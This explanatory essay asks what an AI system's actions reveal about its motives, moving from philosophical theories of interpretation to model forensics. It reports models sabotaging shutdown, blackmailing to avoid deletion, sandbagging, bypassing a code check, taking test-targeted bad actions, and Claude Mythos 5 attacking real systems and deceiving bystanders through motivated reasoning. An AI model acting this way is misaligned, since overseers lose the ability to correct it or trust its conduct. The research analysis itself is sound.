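Suppose the donor asks a helper to take over her giving, and he can find out what happens to each charity's money. He would pick a charity that buys medicine if he followed the ordinary interpretation, but one whose money gets stolen if he followed the perverse interpretation.

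A realist should treat the two interpretations as rival hypotheses. He would give the perverse one a very low probability, but he could be wrong, and he might want to guard against that if a mistake would do serious harm. A follower of Lewis or Davidson would leave the perverse interpretation out of even worst-case reasoning. For him, charity is part of what it is to want something, so an interpretation that badly violates it is false, however well it fits her behaviour.

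A behaviourist would ask which charity she would pick from a list of descriptions. She would pick the one that buys medicine, and he would think there was nothing more to ask about what she really wanted.

If the two interpretations really were equally good, Dennett or Quine would tell the helper to stop looking. He could choose one for practical reasons, but he shouldn't call it a discovery, and it wouldn't make sense to say that he had a 50% chance of being wrong. When the best interpretations conflict, Lewis suggests counting only the attitudes they agree on. The helper would then continue giving, since giving is better than keeping the money on both interpretations, but he would have no basis for switching to another charity.

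Perfect ties like this may never occur outside philosophy. Much more often, no interpretation fits well, as with the woman who chooses a morning class on Sunday and a lie-in on Monday. A realist might keep looking for the want behind both choices. On Lewis's view there may be no such want, because treating either choice as the mistake is a reasonable compromise. If the helper asks her to decide which choice should count, her answer can help settle what she wants from then on, so he may not be learning what she wanted all along.

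## What can be concluded about an AI system's intentions from what it does?

An AI system's action is, by itself, weak evidence of its motive. An observer can often rule out particular motives by changing one feature of the system's situation and checking whether its behaviour changes too, but can rarely narrow them down to one.

Suppose a user asks two AI agents to repay a friend, and both send the money to an address one letter different from the friend's. The first agent also had a secret instruction to pay that address. The second had only ever seen the friend's address misspelt, so it made an honest mistake. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such incidents, describes this pair as a test for investigators, who should be able to incriminate the first agent and clear the second. The essay calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew it was going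 against the user's intentions, and a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm.

The right response to an AI system's behaviour depends on what the system intended. Suppose a company catches a model deleting code that monitors it. If the model was only trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it will probably look for a way round the filter.

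### Why assumptions about people transfer badly

People can settle on one explanation of a stranger's behaviour because they already know roughly what people want. Nobody has that knowledge about AI systems, and training can give them drives that a human observer wouldn't guess. In one test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 received search results containing planted defamatory stories about the company, and it made up other results. An employee who did this would seem to be protecting the company. But Anthropic's investigation found that the model had taken the stories for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, and that its training had taught it to ignore such attacks.

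Small changes in wording can also affect a model much more than they would affect a person. In an experiment by Hopman and colleagues, which the essay reviews, Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion. It blackmailed humans in 86% of runs when the prompt told it to analyse what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and in 18% of runs without that instruction. The 18% still needs explaining, but an observer who saw only the first version would have blamed the threat of deletion for an effect that was mostly due to one instruction.

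A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Some models become more careful, but Lindner and colleagues found that Gemini models sometimes recognised which bad action a test was designed to detect and took it on purpose. Both good and bad behaviour in a test are therefore ambiguous evidence of a model's intentions.

Google DeepMind researchers described a related difficulty with deception detectors in November 2025. To test a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. But labelling an example requires knowing what the model believed and intended, which is what the detector was supposed to reveal.

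Looking for one consistent set of motives in an AI system may not make sense. The essay suggests that one part of a network might drive an action while another part represents a negative judgement of it. It therefore adopts a version of the intentional stance, in which a motive is any simple factor that helps to explain a model's behaviour in many different contexts. A proposed motive must therefore predict something new.

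### Models that resisted being shut down

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models simple maths problems and told them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Even when told to allow the shutdown, o3 and two other OpenAI models sometimes prevented it.

A model that wanted to survive would do this, but so would one that cared only about finishing its maths problems, since it can't finish them once it has shut down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tried to separate the two explanations in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their version, the model had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a message that the next request would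 shut down the machine. To comply, the model had to make that request anyway and give up the chance to submit its answers.

They ran each version of the test 1,000 times. The last two columns show what two simple explanations would lead us to expect.

| Version of the test | Complied at once | If the model is unsure which instruction comes first | If the model has a strong drive to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
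| No advance warning | 7% | Low | Low |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% | Higher | Low |
| Told that allowing the shutdown comes before everything else | 100% | Very high | Low |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% | Very high | Lowest of all |
| Shutdown comes after the task, with no conflict | 100% | Very high | Low |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, which happened 7% of the time. In the other 93% of runs, the model often tried to submit its answers early or save its results, which falls well short of sabotage. Their measure was much stricter than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage.

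The remaining 16% of failures in the second version included more worrying behaviour, such as trying to rename the shutdown file or make it impossible to run. In all of these failures, the model's written reasoning mentioned a need to complete its task or at least keep its progress. In 89% of them, the reasoning also mentioned the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

The third and fourth versions are the best evidence against a strong drive to survive. A threat to wipe and replace the model should have made such a drive more visible, but the model complied every time. With 1,000 successes in a row, a true failure rate above about 0.3% is unlikely, at least for this wording. Given the same instructions, o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs.

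But a third explanation fits every row of the table. The model may have a weak preference for staying on that any clear instruction to allow a shutdown overrides. Even in the last version, the model was told to shut down, so its compliance doesn't show what it would do if it were free to choose. Google DeepMind accepts that the results don't rule out such a preference, but concludes that the environment is too sensitive to wording to reveal one.

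### When clearer instructions didn't work

Palisade's own follow-up, published at about the same time, was less reassuring. Clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but didn't remove it. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". Some resistance remained even when the prompt gave this instruction priority over all others.

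Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their own environment and found that those prompts worked less well than the one they had written. One possible reason is that their prompt also told the model to keep requesting problems. They had noticed that the model sometimes did nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown, which their strict measure counted as failing to comply. The difference in results may therefore depend partly on whether the prompt made clear what counted as complying, though this can't explain why a model would disable a shutdown script.

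Palisade also warned models that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again. Resistance increased substantially in every model tested. This seems to conflict with the 100% compliance under threat of replacement, but the threat may matter only when the instructions leave a model room to decide. That would fit either a weak drive to survive or a model that has read many stories about computers refusing to die and is playing the expected part. Palisade thought that the warning was unrealistic and that the models probably recognised it as fiction.

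One commenter on the Google DeepMind study objected that ambiguous instructions were the wrong explanation. Staying switched on is useful for almost any task. A model may work this out, act on it, and still obey an explicit order to stop because it gives such orders more weight. If so, clearer instructions would prevent one harmful action without changing the reasoning behind it, and that reasoning could lead to others that nobody has thought to prohibit.

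One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a narrow version of this reasoning from a general one. In the narrow version, a model resists shutdown because it would stop the model's current task. In the general version, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. The researcher thought the narrow version explained everything they had seen, and that the general version might exist but was unnecessary. The commenter answered that the general version needs nothing extra, since a model only has to infer that staying on would help with many other tasks too.

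Both sides accept the same results but disagree about what more capable models will do. The version of the test with no conflict provides a little evidence on this. A model that cared about its future tasks would have had a reason to resist shutdown after finishing the current one, but no model resisted. A better test would let the model finish its task, then announce a shutdown that it could easily cancel, without telling it whether to do so.

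In 2026, researchers also reported what they called peer preservation, in which models acted to keep other models running. An unfinished task is a less obvious explanation here, because a model can usually finish its own work after another model shuts down. But it might protect the other model because it treats the situation as a story or avoids deleting anything that looks valuable. Researchers would have to vary how fictional the situation seems and how valuable the other model looks before they could treat the behaviour as evidence that models care about one another.

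### Model forensics

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* is an early example of what *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls model forensics, the investigation of why a model did what it was caught doing. Investigators read the model's written reasoning for possible motives, work out what each motive predicts, and then change one factor at a time to see which predictions hold. They can run the same model from the same point hundreds of times, which is impossible with a person. Rerunning the model this way requires a full record of the conversation and the files, and an incident that involved live websites may be impossible to repeat exactly.

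The essay's main example is Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that seemed lazy. It was asked to add an automatic check to some software and save the change. The software already contained many errors of the kind the check looks for, so the check blocked the save. The model could either fix all the errors or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, and its reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

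The investigators tested three predictions:

- If the model was avoiding work, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix. The rate did fall smoothly with the number of errors.
- If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes say, when asked about the case in the third person, that the errors should stay. It never did.
- If it knew that the developer would disapprove, it should try to hide the shortcut. The investigators let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and expected it to choose a narrow review more often after cheating. It didn't.

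They concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They also listed reasons why the third test might have missed misalignment. The model may have suspected it was being tested, found the choice of review confusing, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide that it had done so.

The last possibility seems especially important, because an employee who openly ignores an instruction he knows his manager cares about is misaligned by the essay's own definition. The model sometimes wrote that its approach was more proper than the user's, which suggests that it distinguished between the two. The first test also leaves some doubt about laziness. More errors mean both more work and more chances to fail, so a model that expected to fail would produce the same curve.

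The essay lists ten cases in which worrying behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. The cases were chosen to make that point, so they don't show how often innocent explanations are right, and some are still debatable. In one, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write instructions to help another model solve maths problems in general, but it often copied in the answers to the practice questions. It stopped when it had to state after each step whether it was at risk of doing this. The investigators took this as a sign of poor judgement, since a reminder was enough to correct it. But having to report on its own behaviour also gave the model a sign that someone was checking, and a model that was cheating deliberately might stop for that reason.

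Another case concerns sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. DeepSeek R1 gave wrong answers to maths questions after reading documentation about what would happen if it scored too well. The investigators found that it often read the documentation as an instruction to underperform. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, disputes whether confusion explains this kind of underperformance. If someone states plainly that the documentation is only background and that the model should do its best, a confused model should answer correctly, while a model that wanted to avoid the consequences of a high score would still have a reason to fail. Even so, a model that obeyed might have wanted to avoid those consequences but given more weight to the instruction to do its best, as in the dispute over shutdown.

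### Recovering a language model's reward

Researchers have also tried to infer the reward behind a language model's answers with IRL. In a common kind of training, a company starts with a model that already writes fluently, rewards good answers, and penalises the model for moving too far from where it began. Let π₀(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the original model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and let β be the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best possible policy, its probabilities are

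π(*y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β).

This is the noisily rational rule again, except that the original model's habits now influence the choice too. Solving for the reward gives

*r*(*x*,*y*) = β ln[π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)] + *c*(*x*),

where *c*(*x*) can be any number for each prompt.

Suppose a trained model apologises in 90% of its replies to a complaint and argues in the other 10%. The reward that this implies depends on what the model did before training:

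| Apologies before training | Apologies after training | Reward for apologising minus reward for arguing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 2.2β |
| 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 90% | −2.4β |

The three models now behave identically, but the company rewarded the first for apologising and penalised the third for it. An observer who has only the trained model can't tell which happened.

With both models and a known β, he can compare the rewards for two answers to the same prompt. He still can't compare answers to different prompts, because *c*(*x*) can take any value for each prompt. For example, he can't tell whether a polite reply to a complaint earned more than a correct answer to a maths question. When a model takes many steps, each with its own reward, it is again uncertain how to divide credit between an action and what follows.

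Researchers can measure the ambiguity with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning by recording how much the probability distribution over reward functions narrows after each round of evidence. As with the gym's value, some of the ambiguity will remain without a new kind of evidence.

A recovered reward describes what training rewarded, which may differ from what the model now pursues. For example, the agent that ran past the coin had received a reward in training for reaching it. The formula also produces a reward function for any pair of models that give every answer a nonzero probability, so a good fit is no evidence that the model has a goal.

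Researchers can test an AI system for goal-directedness more reliably if they examine the activity inside its network as well as its behaviour. Suppose an agent in a maze keeps turning away from the exit. It may not be trying to leave, or it may be wrong about where the exit is. If researchers can read the agent's map of the maze from its internal activity, they can check whether its moves would lead to the exit on that map. They can then alter the map and see whether the agent heads for the exit's new position. This would be much better evidence of a goal than the moves alone, although the researchers would still have to show that the agent uses the map they read.

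### Written reasoning and self-reports

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives observers a record they don't have with people. This record is most useful as a source of hypotheses. The Google DeepMind team might never have thought to clarify the order of priority if Gemini hadn't written about its unfinished task. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a system that could answer any yes-or-no question about a model would be a poor substitute for written reasoning, since investigators would still have to know what to ask.

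But like the woman's remarks about her knee, written reasoning is part of the behaviour that needs explaining. A sentence about a motive may have no influence on the action. In the blackmail experiments, some models wrote about preserving themselves, but Macar and colleagues found that those sentences had a negligible effect on how often the models blackmailed anyone. Without that check, the sentences would have seemed to reveal the models' motive.

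Several of Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises that were connected to the internet by mistake. In July 2026, the company said this seemed to have happened because the models believed the systems were part of a simulation, as their written reasoning often stated. Anthropic corrected itself in a later assessment that year, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what its model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

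In the later assessment, researchers showed fresh copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, the responses that the original had received from the outside systems, one at a time. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real than the original had been. Something about the task had apparently changed how the model read the evidence, so the error wasn't simply due to a lack of ability. Analysis of the network's internal activity also suggested that the model's statements might sometimes be inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than it was, but Anthropic describes this evidence as weak.

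A model's later account of its behaviour can also be unreliable. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer. It may have been hiding something, or it may just tend to give the answer each question seems to invite. The models Palisade tested sometimes admitted to disabling the shutdown script and sometimes reported that they had been instructed to disable it, when they had been told the opposite.

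The shoppers who chose the stockings on the right also gave reasons that had little to do with what caused their choice. But researchers can edit a model's stated reason and rerun the decision. If the action changes, the stated reason probably influenced it.

### The 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried and failed to compromise a real software project. In the attempt, it deceived the people who ran the project, who had nothing to do with the test. The model had often stated that its targets were simulated. If it sincerely believed this, its action was closer to a mistake than to misalignment. In August, AISI said it couldn't yet be certain how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

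For AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, in a simulation with no internet access. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it resumed the task instead of answering questions, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When they then added an explicit order not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

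The model changed its statements after receiving the information about harm, but it was usually the order that changed its behaviour. Simple ignorance is therefore an unlikely explanation, since the model could draw the right conclusion when asked. The model is also unlikely to have been determined to cause harm, because it would then have had little reason to obey the order.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its conclusions depended partly on what would let it carry on. They catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the target was real. For example, the model argued that a proper exercise would never involve attacking an outsider, so the target couldn't be one. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, whereas careless errors should sometimes have supported the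 opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made these errors more often than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

A model can make errors that all point one way without wanting any particular answer. Most people and systems in such exercises are simulated, and a model that started out nearly certain of this would misread evidence in that direction. This explanation fits less well with the finding that the model became more likely to call the person simulated as it continued with the task, although the evidence didn't support this. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the model reasoned this way so that it could complete the task. They say that this is difficult to analyse, and that they lack the information about the model's training they would need to be confident.

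Anthropic published its own interpretation the same day, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic's researchers replayed the incident many times without real internet access. When the replays started from early points, the model began the attack in 83% of them. This fell to 13% when the researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. When the replays started in the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped in only 2% of them, and in 5% when the researchers made it clear that the people were real. Anthropic suggests that the model had built up a kind of "momentum".

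AISI found that evidence of harm made no difference, but Anthropic found that a thought about harm made a large one. Two differences between the experiments help reconcile these results. AISI restarted the model when it was about to carry out its plan, whereas Anthropic found its large effect at earlier points. Anthropic also changed the model's own reasoning, while AISI changed the information it had. A model may ignore a fact in a summary but respond to a worry that seems to be its own.

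Momentum and motivated reasoning predict different behaviour if researchers give the model, in the middle of the attack, an easy and permitted way to finish its task. A model that was reasoning towards whatever would complete the task should take the permitted way and might start to describe the target accurately, whereas one carried along by what it had already done should continue the attack. Neither organisation appears to have reported this test.

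Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But the deception doesn't show what the model believed about its targets, because a model that thought they were characters in an exercise would have deceived them too.

The organisations also differ on why newer Anthropic models behave much better in replays and simulations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Anthropic's study of the earlier break-ins gives its explanation some independent support, because adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation. AISI bases its doubt on what the models wrote. The newer models raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often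 than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of AISI's simulated runs.

Two models can also score equally well for different reasons. In AISI's simulations of 100 scenarios, neither Anthropic's Opus 5.5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ever completed an attack. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if those obstacles were removed, which Järviniemi and colleagues could test by making an attack easier. It is harder to find out what Opus 5.5 would do if it didn't suspect a test, because the researchers would have to build a simulation that it believed was real.
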